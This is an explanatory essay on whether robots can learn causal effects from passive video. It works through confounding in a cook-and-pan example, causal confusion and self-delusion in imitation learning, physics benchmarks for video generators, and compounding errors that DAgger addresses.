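The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) call seeing, doing and imagining in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Seeing concerns what usually goes with what, such as how often dinner spoils when a cook has taken the pan off the heat, and is written as the ordinary conditional probability $P(y \mid a)$. Doing concerns what would happen if someone took the pan off whatever the circumstances, written $P(y \mid do(a))$. Imagining concerns how a case that is already over would have gone if someone had acted differently, such as whether a cook who left the pan on and burned the dinner would have saved it by taking the pan off.

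A robot that plans needs to know what effects its actions would have, but a model trained to predict video learns which observations tend to go together. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that even complete knowledge of such associations is almost always too little to answer every question about the effects of actions. Watching may still answer some of these questions, but this requires assumptions that describing associations does not, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) point out in *Causal Inference*.

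### A cook who can smell burning

Suppose a cook smells burning in 20 per cent of dinners. She takes the pan off the heat in 90 per cent of those cases, and in 10 per cent of the rest for other reasons. If the food is burning, it spoils 40 per cent of the time with the pan off and 90 per cent with it on. If it isn't burning, the figures are 5 and 10 per cent. Taking the pan off therefore helps in both situations. Over 1,000 dinners, the expected numbers are:

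| | Pan taken off | Of these, spoiled | Pan left on | Of these, spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning | 180 | 72 | 20 | 18 |
| Not burning | 80 | 4 | 720 | 72 |
| All dinners | 260 | 76 (29%) | 740 | 90 (12%) |

Of the pans the cook takes off the heat, 69 per cent were already burning, compared with 3 per cent of those she leaves on. A viewer who can't smell the burning sees only the bottom row, in which dinner spoils more than twice as often after she takes the pan off, and would wrongly conclude that taking it off ruins food.

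To find the effect of taking the pan off, write $u$ for whether the food is burning. The two probabilities weight the same outcomes differently:

$$P(y \mid a) = \sum_u P(y \mid a, u)\, P(u \mid a), \qquad P(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_u P(y \mid a, u)\, P(u).$$

A cook who always takes the pan off, regardless of the smell, will find it burning only 20 per cent of the time, so the chance of spoilage is $0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.05$, or 12 per cent. If the cook always leaves the pan on, the chance is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1$, or 26 per cent. But the viewer sees food spoil 29 per cent of the time when cooks take the pan off and 12 per cent when they leave it on. The viewer therefore learns that taking the pan off increases spoilage, when it actually reduces it.

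This mistake would make a robot spoil more dinners than the cook, who spoils about 17 per cent. A robot that cloned her behaviour without a sense of smell would take the pan off at random in 26 per cent of dinners and spoil 22 per cent. A robot that used the videos to predict outcomes and then chose the action with the better prediction would always leave the pan on and spoil 26 per cent, the worst result available. In this example, which ignores undercooked food, the robot would do best by always taking the pan off.

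Filming a million dinners would only make the misleading figures more precise. The same figures would appear if there were no smell, cooks took pans off at random, and taking a pan off really did raise spoilage from 12 to 29 per cent, so no statistic computed from the visible actions and results could distinguish the two cases.

The cook's action is visible throughout, so recovering missing actions would not help. Even when every action is known, a model of the next observation, $p(o' \mid o, a)$, describes the effect of taking action $a$ only if the observation $o$ includes whatever influenced both the person's choice and the outcome. Otherwise, the model's predictions also reflect the person's reasons for choosing that action.

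Working out what would have happened under a different action is harder still. Among burning dinners that spoiled with the pan left on, taking it off would have saved between 56 and 67 per cent. Even unlimited trials could not narrow that range without further assumptions, because nobody can observe the same dinner both with the pan left on and with it taken off.

### When an agent treats its own choice as a clue

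An agent can also misread its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report, illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Engineers train a model on the expert's choices and their results, with no record of what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

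When the model then has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random but treats the choice as if the expert had made it. It therefore predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion and distinguish it from wrong conclusions about other people's actions, such as the viewer's in the cook example.

Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, here the location of the prize, and $o$ the result. If the expert acted, the action is evidence about $\theta$. If the agent acted without knowing $\theta$, only the result is:

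$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a), \qquad P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert, who knows which is best, pulls it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose an agent trained on this expert pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that lever 3 is best, relative to any other lever, to a third. But if the agent treats its own pull as evidence of what the expert would do, it also multiplies those odds by six, because the expert is six times as likely to pull lever 3 when it is best. The odds therefore double, even though the agent lost.

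In two of the three sample runs of this version, the agent settled mainly on a wrong lever. In one of them, it pulled the wrong lever 19 times out of 20 and won only five times. When it treated its actions as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of all three runs. A kitchen robot could make the same error if it happened to take a pan off the heat and then interpreted this as the cook's decision. It would estimate the chance of burning at 69 per cent instead of 20, and might throw away a good dinner.

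The correction is easy to write down but hard to learn from recordings. In Ortega and colleagues' training method, the agent acts, then an expert who knows the hidden fact says what they would have done at that point. A recording can't provide this, because once the agent departs from what the expert did, the rest of the recording shows the results of the expert's action instead of the agent's. Switching to a recording that begins with the agent's action doesn't work either, because the prize may have been in the other box that time. More recordings would not help, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered learning such a policy from demonstrations alone an open problem. However, the error shrinks to almost nothing when the agent's observations reveal the hidden fact, as they often do.

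### Copying a cue that only accompanies the action

The cook's viewer lacks information, but a learner can also go wrong when it has all the information the demonstrator had, and more. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees only the road, and the other also sees the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network that sees the light can use it to predict the driver's braking almost perfectly, so it learns to brake when the light is on. When this network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

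The first mistake is about the causes of the demonstrator's actions, whereas the cook example was about their effects. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, defines causal confusion as when the learner sees everything the expert saw but doesn't know which parts mattered. De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced it in the video game Pong by printing the player's previous action as a small number on the screen. A policy given the number predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better than one without it, but scored worse when it played.

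They also cite a driving test in a realistic video game, in which another team gave one of two otherwise identical policies the car's recent path. That policy predicted the demonstrator's actions better but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though the numbers varied widely between runs. A policy can therefore predict recorded behaviour well and still drive badly, which is another reason to test agents by letting them act.

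Video for training agents contains many such cues, like the gamepad drawings that the NitroGen team had to cover. Ordinary objects can also be cues. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to make coffee with the cup always next to a bowl, and then finds the cup by looking for the bowl. Web video should help here because it shows many kitchens where the cup has no bowl beside it. Variety helps much less with a cue like the brake light, which comes on during braking in every car that has one.

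De Haan and colleagues' remedy required the agent to act. They trained one network that could follow any assumption about which inputs mattered, ran it under different assumptions, and kept the assumption that earned the highest reward. This took tens of trials in two simple control tasks. Other remedies avoid trials but need extra information. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses only recordings, but relies on knowing in advance that the misleading cue is the previous action. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human demonstrators looked. A headset with eye tracking could add these to first-person video, but older web video lacks them.

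### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a result close to the claim that every capable agent needs causal knowledge, which neither de Haan's nor Ortega's result shows. They consider an agent that has to make good decisions after an intervention changes its environment, for example by fixing a variable at some value. The agent is told what has changed but gets no chance to practise. If it chooses optimally under all such interventions and random mixtures of them, its choices alone are almost always enough to reconstruct the causal model, meaning which variables affect which and with what probabilities. The reconstruction covers every variable that affects how well the agent does. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is slightly inaccurate.

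The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a robot takes no part in the cooking and only decides whether to order a backup pizza, which is worthwhile if dinner has more than a 20 per cent chance of spoiling. Experimenters tell it that someone will take the pan off in a fraction $p$ of dinners, regardless of the smell. The true chance of spoilage is then

$$0.12p + 0.26(1 - p),$$

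so a robot with the right causal model orders pizza when $p$ is below about 0.43. A robot that learned the association from the videos puts the chance at $0.29p + 0.12(1 - p)$ and orders pizza when $p$ is above about 0.46. Their orders show which of them has learned what taking the pan off does, although neither has touched the pan.

The theorem applies however the agent was trained, so it does not rule out learning from video. But if a set of videos fits two causal models that call for different decisions, an agent trained on those videos alone can't be sure to choose well under whichever model is true, even with a larger network or more computation. Richens and Everitt say that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined.

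The result has two limits that matter for robots. The proof covers only decisions that don't alter the environment, like ordering the pizza, although Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended. It also assumes that the agent can handle an enormous range of changes. A useful tea-making robot might face only a few of these changes and could manage with partial causal knowledge, or with none about the things in its kitchen that never change. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a follow-up, also found that an optimal agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need to learn the probabilities with which its actions change the world.

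### When watching is enough

Watching does reveal the effect of an action if the viewer can see whatever influenced both the choice and the outcome. Call that visible information $v$. Then

$$P(y \mid do(a), v) = P(y \mid a, v),$$

and a viewer can simply compare cases with the same $v$. If burning food always smoked visibly, a viewer could compare smoking pans that the cook took off with smoking pans that she left on, and would find the correct 40 and 90 per cent. People must also sometimes do each thing in each situation. If the cook never left a burning pan on the heat, no video would show what happens when someone does.

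Partial visibility helps less than one might expect. Suppose smoke appears in 80 per cent of burning dinners and never otherwise, and the cook still goes by smell. In the clips without smoke, food still spoils more often when she takes the pan off (16 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent when she leaves it on), because a few of the pans she took off were burning without smoke. A viewer who compares smoky and smokeless clips separately and then combines the results will correctly conclude that taking the pan off helps overall, but will estimate the benefit at only about 3 percentage points, when it is really 14.

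Speech can supply the missing information. A presenter who says "I can smell it catching" tells the viewer that the food is starting to burn, which is one reason narrated video may teach effects that silent video can't. A model trained on many recipes may also infer, as most viewers would, that cooks take pans off the heat because something is burning, a causal assumption that comes from the text and not the footage.

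Observation also works when the hidden information doesn't influence the choice. A cook who takes every pan off the heat after exactly ten minutes because a timer rings is unintentionally running an experiment, since the timer rings whether or not the pan is burning. A glass that someone knocks over by accident is good evidence about what happens to falling glasses. People on film sometimes experiment deliberately too, for instance by frying two steaks and changing only one thing between them.

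### Learning how to experiment

Watching experiments may teach an agent how to experiment, as well as what those experiments found. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* whether an agent could learn from recordings how to find out the effects of its own actions. They compared this to reading a textbook about past experiments and then carrying out new ones.

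Their simplest test used five variables, A to E, connected by causal links that differed from one episode to the next. An expert first set each variable in turn and saw what happened to the others. The expert then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best action. A network learned to imitate the expert by behavioural cloning and never acted during training. In every training example, changing D had no effect on E. During testing, the best way to raise E worked through D, and in the hardest cases the best action was to change D directly.

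The agent had to discover this through its own experiments, and it succeeded, earning close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best choices more often than they matched those of any of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations. In a version with ten variables, the agent also learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even for combinations it had never seen.

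The agent needed to experiment at test time. When it could only observe the variables before pursuing its goal, it did much worse, though still better than with no information. It also needed training data with many different arrangements of causal links. The main training data covered 1,277 arrangements. With 428, the agent did less well on new arrangements, and with 195 it did poorly.

Explanations also helped when the data were confounded. In one test, the rewarded object had a distinctive colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning one feature, such as shape, later chose by that feature when the three no longer coincided. Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, was given four worked examples of experimenting to find the right feature. It could apply the same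 strategy when the right feature was one that had never been right in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

These results count against a broad version of Pearl's argument. Lampinen and colleagues quote him as saying that a system which optimises any property of observed data stays at the level of association. They reply that a passive learner's data can still include interventions, because other people's experiments may be recorded in it.

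However, their expert was unusually easy to learn from, because it changed one variable at a time, in order, and the recordings listed every action. Few home cooks work like that. The researchers also note that their worlds were small and simple compared with the real one. The study therefore shows that an agent can learn to experiment from recordings of experiments, but it doesn't show that ordinary web video contains enough of them.

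Suppose a robot learned this strategy and tried it on the pan. Without a sense of smell, it would need roughly 120 dinners with the pan off and 120 with it on to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 12 and 26 per cent at the usual standard of statistical significance. With a smoke detector, it could compare only burning pans and would need about a dozen in each group.

The robot would also have to keep its own results separate from what it had watched. If it pooled its own dinners with 1,000 filmed ones, it would need about 510 dinners of each kind before the combined figures favoured taking the pan off. That number grows in proportion to the video, so a system that pools the two kinds of evidence becomes harder to correct the more it has watched. With a million filmed dinners, the robot would need about half a million of each kind.

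### Kittens and Sutton's objection

A 1963 experiment seems to show that even basic perception requires acting. *Rediscovering Richard Held* recounts how Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten could walk, and its movements pulled the other along in a cart, so both saw much the same things. The researchers then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, an apparent drop beside a shallow step. The kittens that had walked told the two sides apart, but the passive ones showed no sign of it. Held and Hein concluded that self-generated movement is crucial for developing visual skills.

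*Where Is the Action in Perception?* discusses another possible explanation, that both kittens saw the same things but the passive one had not learned to connect what it saw with how to move. Inattention could also explain the result, and a later replication added passive kittens that could control when their cart moved, to make them more attentive. If the passive kitten lacked only the connection between sight and movement, the experiment fits the middle reading of the video claim quite well. Watching could teach a robot to see a drop, and a limited amount of its own experience could teach it which commands keep it away from the edge.

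Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, thinks that starting from imitation is a mistake. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that language models learn what a person would say in a situation, not what will happen as a result. Sutton thinks knowledge is about an agent's own stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and the agent can check it by acting and seeing what follows. It cannot do this with recordings of what other people did. He also said that imitation is not a basic learning process in animals, and that infants learn by trying things.

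Part of this criticism applies less to video than to text, because a video model predicts what happens next in the world and the next frame shows whether it was right. But the events it predicts follow other people's actions. Someone watching the cook could predict every dinner she spoils and still choose the wrong action, which supports Sutton's insistence that an agent learn from the consequences of its own actions.

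Patel replied that imitation can give an agent a reasonable starting point, from which it succeeds often enough to learn by experience. He also cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of Arctic seal hunting, which has so many steps that nobody could work them out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted the account but called such learning a small addition to trial and error. He also conceded that human knowledge is not a bad starting point in principle, but based his argument on the history of AI, in which methods that learn from experience have repeatedly outperformed methods built on human knowledge.

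VPT, the Minecraft agent, gives some support to both of them, since it needed video to get started and then long practice to make its best tools. Sutton's argument that watching can't replace experiencing the consequences of one's own actions is persuasive, but his argument that watching is a poor way to begin is much less persuasive.

### Which effects watching can teach

Video is best suited to teaching effects that depend on things a camera can see. A cup falls when a hand lets go of it, whether or not the person meant to drop it, and it will also fall when a robot opens its gripper. The same is true of tilting a jug, opening a drawer or putting a lid on a pan. Physics benchmarks can test how much of this current video models have learned, but nothing about the data prevents them from learning it.

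Watching is least reliable for learning the effects of adjustments that skilled people make in response to smell, heat, weight or touch. Cooks add water because the dough feels dry and turn down the heat because the pan sounds wrong. If the recording lacks that information, a model may underestimate the effect of the adjustment or even get its direction wrong. Video also can't show what a particular motor command does to a particular robot's arm.

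Adding action data may not correct these mistakes if people chose the actions. A teleoperator in the kitchen can smell the pan as well as any cook, so their demonstrations will contain the same misleading association. Robot companies could avoid much of this by letting operators perceive the kitchen only through the robot's sensors, so that they could act on a smell only if the robot recorded it too. For the remaining cases, the robot would have to vary its own actions and measure what happens, which is much riskier when a mistake could set the pan on fire than when it would only overcook an onion.

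## What tests show about physical cause and effect in video models

A model trained on enough video could in principle learn how far a mug slides along a table, because video of sliding mugs shows everything needed to learn this. But a model can appear to have learned it and still be unable to predict the effect of a push.

Suppose a hand pushes the mug and lets go. A generated clip looks plausible if the mug slides a little way and stops. The trajectory is correct only if the mug stops where a real one would, after a distance

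$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $v$ is its speed when the hand lets go, and $\mu$ (friction) and $g$ (gravity) are as before. At 1 metre per second with a coefficient of 0.4, the mug slides 13 centimetres. A harder push that doubles its speed should send it four times as far, perhaps off the table. A model that shows 13 centimetres for both pushes produces two plausible clips, one of them correct, but can't help a robot decide how hard to push.

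### Learning mechanics from simulated balls

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can learn physical laws from video. They trained video generators from scratch on simulated clips of balls that rolled at constant speed, collided or fell in an arc. Each model received the first three frames of a clip, enough to work out the balls' speeds, and generated the rest.

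Within the range of sizes and speeds used in training, the models were almost perfect. For rolling balls, a network with 310 million parameters trained on 3 million clips had a velocity error of 0.012, barely above the 0.010 that came from the measuring method. Outside that range, its error was 0.427. More data did not reliably help. A smaller network's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328 with ten times as many clips, then rose to 0.358 with ten times as many again.

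The models seemed to imitate the most similar training clip instead of applying a rule. A model trained on fast balls moving in both directions could make a slow ball reverse direction for no reason, and one trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a red square into a ball.

Scale did help models handle new combinations of familiar things. In a second simulation, each scene contained four of eight kinds of object, such as jars and bars. When the researchers increased the training data from 6 combinations to 60, with ten times as many clips, the share of generated clips that looked abnormal for unseen combinations fell from 67 to 10 per cent. A kitchen robot will mostly face new combinations of this kind. However, people judged the generated clips by whether they looked physically plausible, the easiest of the three standards to meet.

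### From realistic pictures to measured motion

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 66 filmed experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets. A model has to continue each film, and its score depends on whether things move in the right place, at the right time and by the right amount. The researchers filmed every experiment twice and used the difference between the takes to set the highest score a model could be expected to get. They found that the realism of a model's videos had little to do with how well it predicted the physics.

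Some of the errors came from the test itself. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos. One prompt described a ball rolling towards a rubber duck without indicating its speed. When they corrected the prompts, removed irrelevant movement from the reference videos and revised the scoring, the ranking of six models changed considerably, and Wan 2.2 fell from first to third.

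Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, argue that video models are starting to acquire general abilities, as language models did. They tested Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, announced five months apart, on visual tasks that neither model was specially trained for, and compared the results to show how quickly performance was improving. But a language model rewrites each prompt before Veo receives it, and the researchers acknowledge that this language model probably solved some of the tasks. Success at these visual tasks also doesn't show that a video model gets physical quantities right.

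Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured those quantities directly in *GAUGE*. They recorded real objects with motion-capture cameras, then had five image-to-video models and Google's interactive model Genie 3 continue the same scenes from a single image. Under constant acceleration, an object that starts from rest covers a distance proportional to the square of the elapsed time. In several generated clips, objects followed this rule fairly well but with the wrong acceleration.

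| Test | Real value | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden block sliding down a slope | 2.58 m/s² | 2.06 m/s² |
| Metal block sliding down a slope | 2.67 m/s² | 0.43 m/s² |
| Falling rubber ball | 9.81 m/s² | 1.84 m/s² |
| Time for one swing of a pendulum | 1.06 s | 1.83 s |
| Share of momentum passed on in a Newton's cradle | about 1 | 0.76 |

Slow motion alone does not explain these errors. If a model slowed everything down by a factor $\alpha$, a pendulum would take $\alpha$ times as long to swing and a ball's acceleration would fall by a factor of $\alpha^2$. The pendulum generated by Wan 2.7 took 1.7 times as long to swing as it should have, but its ball fell as if time had slowed 7.8-fold. Speeding up its clips by a single factor could correct either error but not both. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) extends such measurements to 40 tasks, including melting ice and surface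 tension, and also finds that clips can be coherent over time but fail explicit physical tests.

### Balls that climb higher than they started

The speed of generated motion also depends on the length of the clip. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Without State*, tested nine models in September 2026 and varied clip length in four of them. In three of the four, the time a ball took to complete its motion increased almost in proportion to clip length. Since apparent gravity varies with the inverse square of that time, it was roughly six or seven times as strong in a three-second clip as in an eight-second one. The accelerations measured in GAUGE may therefore partly reflect the length of its clips. Web video may have contributed, since it includes slow-motion footage and often isn't labeled with its playback speed.

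Another of their tests works at any playback speed. For a ball released from rest at height $h_0$, ignoring small losses,

$$v^2 = 2g(h_0 - h),$$

so it can't cross a barrier higher than its starting point. The generated balls crossed 43 of 49 such barriers, although the prompts said only that the ball moved under gravity.

Li and colleagues found that a different equation described the generated motion better:

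$$\dot v = -g\,h'(s) - b(v - v_c).$$

The first term speeds the ball up or slows it down according to the slope beneath it, $h'(s)$. The second moves the ball's speed back towards a preferred speed $v_c$, at a rate set by $b$. With $b = 0$, the ball conserves energy. With the values that fitted the clips, a slope affected a ball's speed for less than a second, so a ball might slow slightly on a hill, but its speed did not depend on how far it had climbed in total.

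The wording of the prompt could also override the physics. When the prompt said that a ball would bounce off some paddles and land in a tray, the ball landed there in at least 98 per cent of usable clips from six of seven models. The researchers then simulated where the ball should have gone, given its position and speed after its last correct bounce. In these simulations, the ball reached the tray in only 24 to 86 per cent of cases for those six models. If a robot used such a model to check whether its plan would put a cup in the sink, the model might generate a clip of the plan succeeding because the prompt described that outcome.

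In three models, adding a small bump to the track changed the ball's path before the ball reached the bump. Many video generators produce all the frames of a clip together, so later events can affect earlier ones.

### Changing one thing in the same scene

Comparing two actions from the same starting point is closer to what a robot has to do when it plans. In *What-If World*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) gave nine models real frames from driving and robot-arm footage. For each frame, they wrote two prompts that differed in one detail, such as whether a robot pressed gently or hard. Neither prompt stated the result. An AI judge checked whether the two videos ended differently in the way physics predicts. Across the study's checks, the judge agreed with human labels 82 per cent of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other.

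The best model, Grok Imagine, produced the right difference in 45 per cent of pairs. Its overall score was 52 per cent, but that also counts keeping the background the same, which two identical videos would do perfectly. Across all nine models, the success rate was 40 per cent when the prompts changed the force or degree of an action, 14 per cent when they changed surface friction and 7 per cent when they changed an object's mass, which often can't be seen in the starting frame. This order suggests that models respond best to changes with easily visible results.

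Few of the failures come from the pairs that Cai and colleagues emphasise, in which both videos look convincing but don't differ as they should. In 314 cases, both videos passed every separate check, including whether the model had followed the instruction, and the final difference was wrong in only 8 per cent of these. Many other videos never showed the requested action, so some of the failures may reflect poor control through text. A model that takes robot commands as input might do better.

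In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open video models on simulated chain reactions, such as falling dominoes. They removed, moved or resized an object, or changed only its mass, and used the simulation to calculate the effect of each change. The models rarely changed the motion in the right way, and often altered motion that should have stayed the same.

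The models also did poorly before anything was changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the regions in which objects moved overlapped the correct regions by 0.19 on average, but by only 0.04 when the timing had to match too. Describing the whole chain of events in the prompt raised the second figure to just 0.07. Exact timing is a harsh test, because small differences grow in a chain reaction. But in 84 per cent of 90 clips the researchers examined, the first failure was more basic than a timing error: objects did not stay consistent, or an expected event did not happen.

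The same prompt can produce different videos, so it is hard to tell whether a difference between two separately generated videos is due to chance. *Twin Rollouts* (Ma, Shi and Xu, 2026) proposes a stricter test for models that generate video step by step in response to actions. The model generates two continuations with the same past and the same random noise, and only the actions from a chosen moment differ. Any difference in something the actions could not have affected is then a mistake by the model. The paper also proposes rewarding the model for matching a simulator restarted from that moment with the other action. This would train the model on what would have happened under a different action, which ordinary video can't show.

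### Whether scale is closing the gap

Some comparisons favour larger or newer models. In the chain-reaction tests, the larger of two Wan 2.2 models scored 0.31 for the location of motion and 0.08 for location and timing together. The smaller model scored 0.15 and 0.03, though the two also differ in design. In What-If World, Seedance 2.0 produced the right difference in 32 per cent of pairs, up from 26 per cent for Seedance 1.5.

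But the newest models still make elementary mistakes. In all 16 of their attempts, Wan 3.0 and two versions of Seedance 2.0 sent a ball over a barrier it should not have been able to clear. The older Wan 2.2 did so in two of six attempts. These samples are too small to show that newer models are worse, but they show no sign of progress either. A single model's score can also change over time. Rädsch and colleagues found that Sora 2 did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025.

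Among these experiments, only Kang and colleagues' varied model size and the amount of data under controlled conditions, and their networks were tiny by current standards. Together, the results suggest that scale helps models show familiar events in familiar places, but there is little evidence that it corrects their errors about quantities or hidden properties. The survey *World Models* (2026) leaves open whether passive video can be enough or models also need to interact with the world.

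### How much accuracy a robot needs

A robot that looks again after every movement can tolerate large errors. Suppose it has to move a mug a distance $D$, and the mug always moves $k$ times as far as the robot's model predicts. If the robot repeatedly makes the movement that should close the remaining gap, the distance left after $n$ attempts is

$$(1-k)^n D.$$

If the mug moves half as far as predicted, about 3 per cent of the original distance remains after five attempts. But if it moves more than twice as far as predicted, each correction makes the error larger. The error also grows if the model predicts the wrong direction, because $k$ is then negative.

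A robot could also use its first push to estimate $k$ and adjust the next one. This works if the model's error is consistent, but the errors in these tests varied with the material, the task and the length of the clip.

A robot may also notice an error too late to correct it. A cup that falls from an 80-centimetre counter hits the floor in 0.4 seconds. A model using the most accurate acceleration from GAUGE's falling-ball test would predict that the cup had fallen only 15 centimetres by then. A robot relying on that prediction would reach for the cup after it had hit the floor.

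A model used to choose between actions can get the quantities wrong as long as it ranks the actions correctly. Conventional physics simulators make large errors too. In GAUGE, the best simulator's error for a bouncing ball was almost 16 times the typical variation between real trials. Yet SIMPLER, an earlier project cited by Wang and colleagues, found that carefully matched simulations can reliably predict which robot policies will do better in reality. Current video models often fail even to rank actions correctly, because they show much the same result for different actions. A robot can learn from its own attempts which action was better, but such a model gives it little help in choosing the first one. Cai and colleagues have not tested how their scores relate to performance in use, so it is unclear how much better video models must become before robots can rely on them for planning.

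## Failures and recoveries that edited video leaves out

A robot that misjudges a push will sometimes knock over a mug and then have to clean up and carry on, but published videos seldom show how to do this. Someone who spills the milk while filming a tea tutorial can wipe the counter, start again and upload only the second take. They will probably also cut the wait for the kettle to boil, the struggle with a new box of teabags and the search for a spoon.

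### Selection by editors and by dataset builders

In the feature-film scenes that *The Anatomy of Video Editing* (2022) analyses, the average shot lasts 3.81 seconds, and a scene joins about 35 shots from about six camera set-ups. Instructional videos probably have fewer cuts. But if they were cut as often, about one in four pairs of neighbouring frames would span a cut for a model that saw one frame per second, like the one Tong and colleagues trained. A latent action model would have to encode each cut as if it were an action. Software can detect most cuts and drop those pairs, but it can't restore what happened between the shots.

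Researchers then select again from what people have published. To build the HowTo100M dataset, Miech, Zhukov and colleagues (2019) searched YouTube for more than 23,000 tasks, such as painting furniture, and kept only videos among the top 200 results for each. They also removed videos with fewer than 100 views, because these were often of poor quality or amateurish. This suited their goal of matching speech with pictures, but a robot may learn more from amateur videos that show mistakes, such as spilled milk, than from professional videos that show none.

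Unedited recordings give some idea of how much editing removes. *Assembly101* (2022) contains recordings of adults assembling children's toys. Of about 60,000 assembly steps, 15.9 per cent were mistakes and 6.7 per cent were corrections, so an editor who removed both would discard more than a fifth of the steps. In one case, someone attached a toy's cabin before its interior and had to take the cabin off again to fit the interior. The participants weren't especially clumsy, since the researchers gave 47 per cent of the sequences their top rating for skill. People presumably make fewer mistakes in tasks they do every day, such as making tea, so these figures may not apply to kitchens.

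Selection also hides how risky each way of doing something is. Suppose half of all cooks turn an omelette by tossing it, which works 30 per cent of the time, and the other half use a spatula, which works 95 per cent of the time. If cooks publish only their successes, the share of clips that show method $a$ is

$$P(a \mid \text{published}) \propto \pi(a)\, P(\text{success} \mid a).$$

Tosses then make up 24 per cent of the clips, and every one lands in the pan. A viewer can't tell from their rarity whether tossing is difficult, because the clips would look the same if both methods always worked and only 24 per cent of cooks liked to toss. More published clips would not settle the question, but unedited video of a few evenings in ordinary kitchens might.

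### How a small error rate becomes a large one

The lack of failures in edited video matters most after a robot makes its first mistake. For example, the gripper might close two centimetres to the left of a kettle's handle and push the kettle askew. The tutorials never show this situation, so a robot trained by behavioural cloning has no example to copy. Its next movement is likely to be worse than its last, taking it further from anything in its training videos.

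In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed how badly this can go. Let $\epsilon$ be the rate at which the policy departs from the demonstrator's action, averaged over the situations the demonstrator encounters. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a task with $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $\pi^*$ be the demonstrator. Then

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon.$$

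The square comes from two factors of $T$. Until its first mistake, the policy meets only situations that the demonstrator would have met, so its chance of making that mistake at any one step is at most $\epsilon$ on average. The mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps, and afterward the policy may do badly at every remaining step, of which there can be up to $T$. With 100 steps and a mistake rate of one in a thousand, the bound allows the policy to waste the equivalent of ten full steps more than the demonstrator.

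This is a worst case, and many tasks are more forgiving. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that problems exist in which the cost really does grow this fast. They also give a better bound for a policy whose mistake rate is $\epsilon$ in the situations that it reaches itself:

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + u T \epsilon.$$

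Here $u$ is the most that any single mistake could add to the cost if the demonstrator took over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator could always recover in three steps, as with a dropped teabag, the extra cost in the example would be at most 0.3 instead of 10. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the task, as smashing the teapot would, $u$ may be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

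Robots make the difference easy to see, because a long task contains so many chances to fail. Suppose a robot has a 1 per cent chance at each step of a slip that will end the task unless the robot repairs it. If it can repair nothing, it completes 100 steps with probability

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

If a robot slips on 1 per cent of steps but can repair nine slips in ten, only 0.1 per cent of steps cause the task to fail, and the probability of completing 100 steps is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90 per cent. Without repairs, the robot would have to slip a tenth as often to do as well. This estimate is rough because slips may not be independent and repairs may carry risks. It still suggests that a robot company might gain more from teaching recovery than from making each movement more precise, and recovery is what a video editor is most likely to cut.

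### DAgger, or asking the demonstrator again

Ross and colleagues proposed a training method called DAgger (dataset aggregation) to lower the mistake rate in the situations the learner reaches. An expert first demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstrations as in ordinary cloning. The learner then attempts the task, and the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each situation it gets into, including the awkward ones. Engineers add these answers to the original data, retrain the policy on everything and repeat. Finally, they keep the version that does best in testing.

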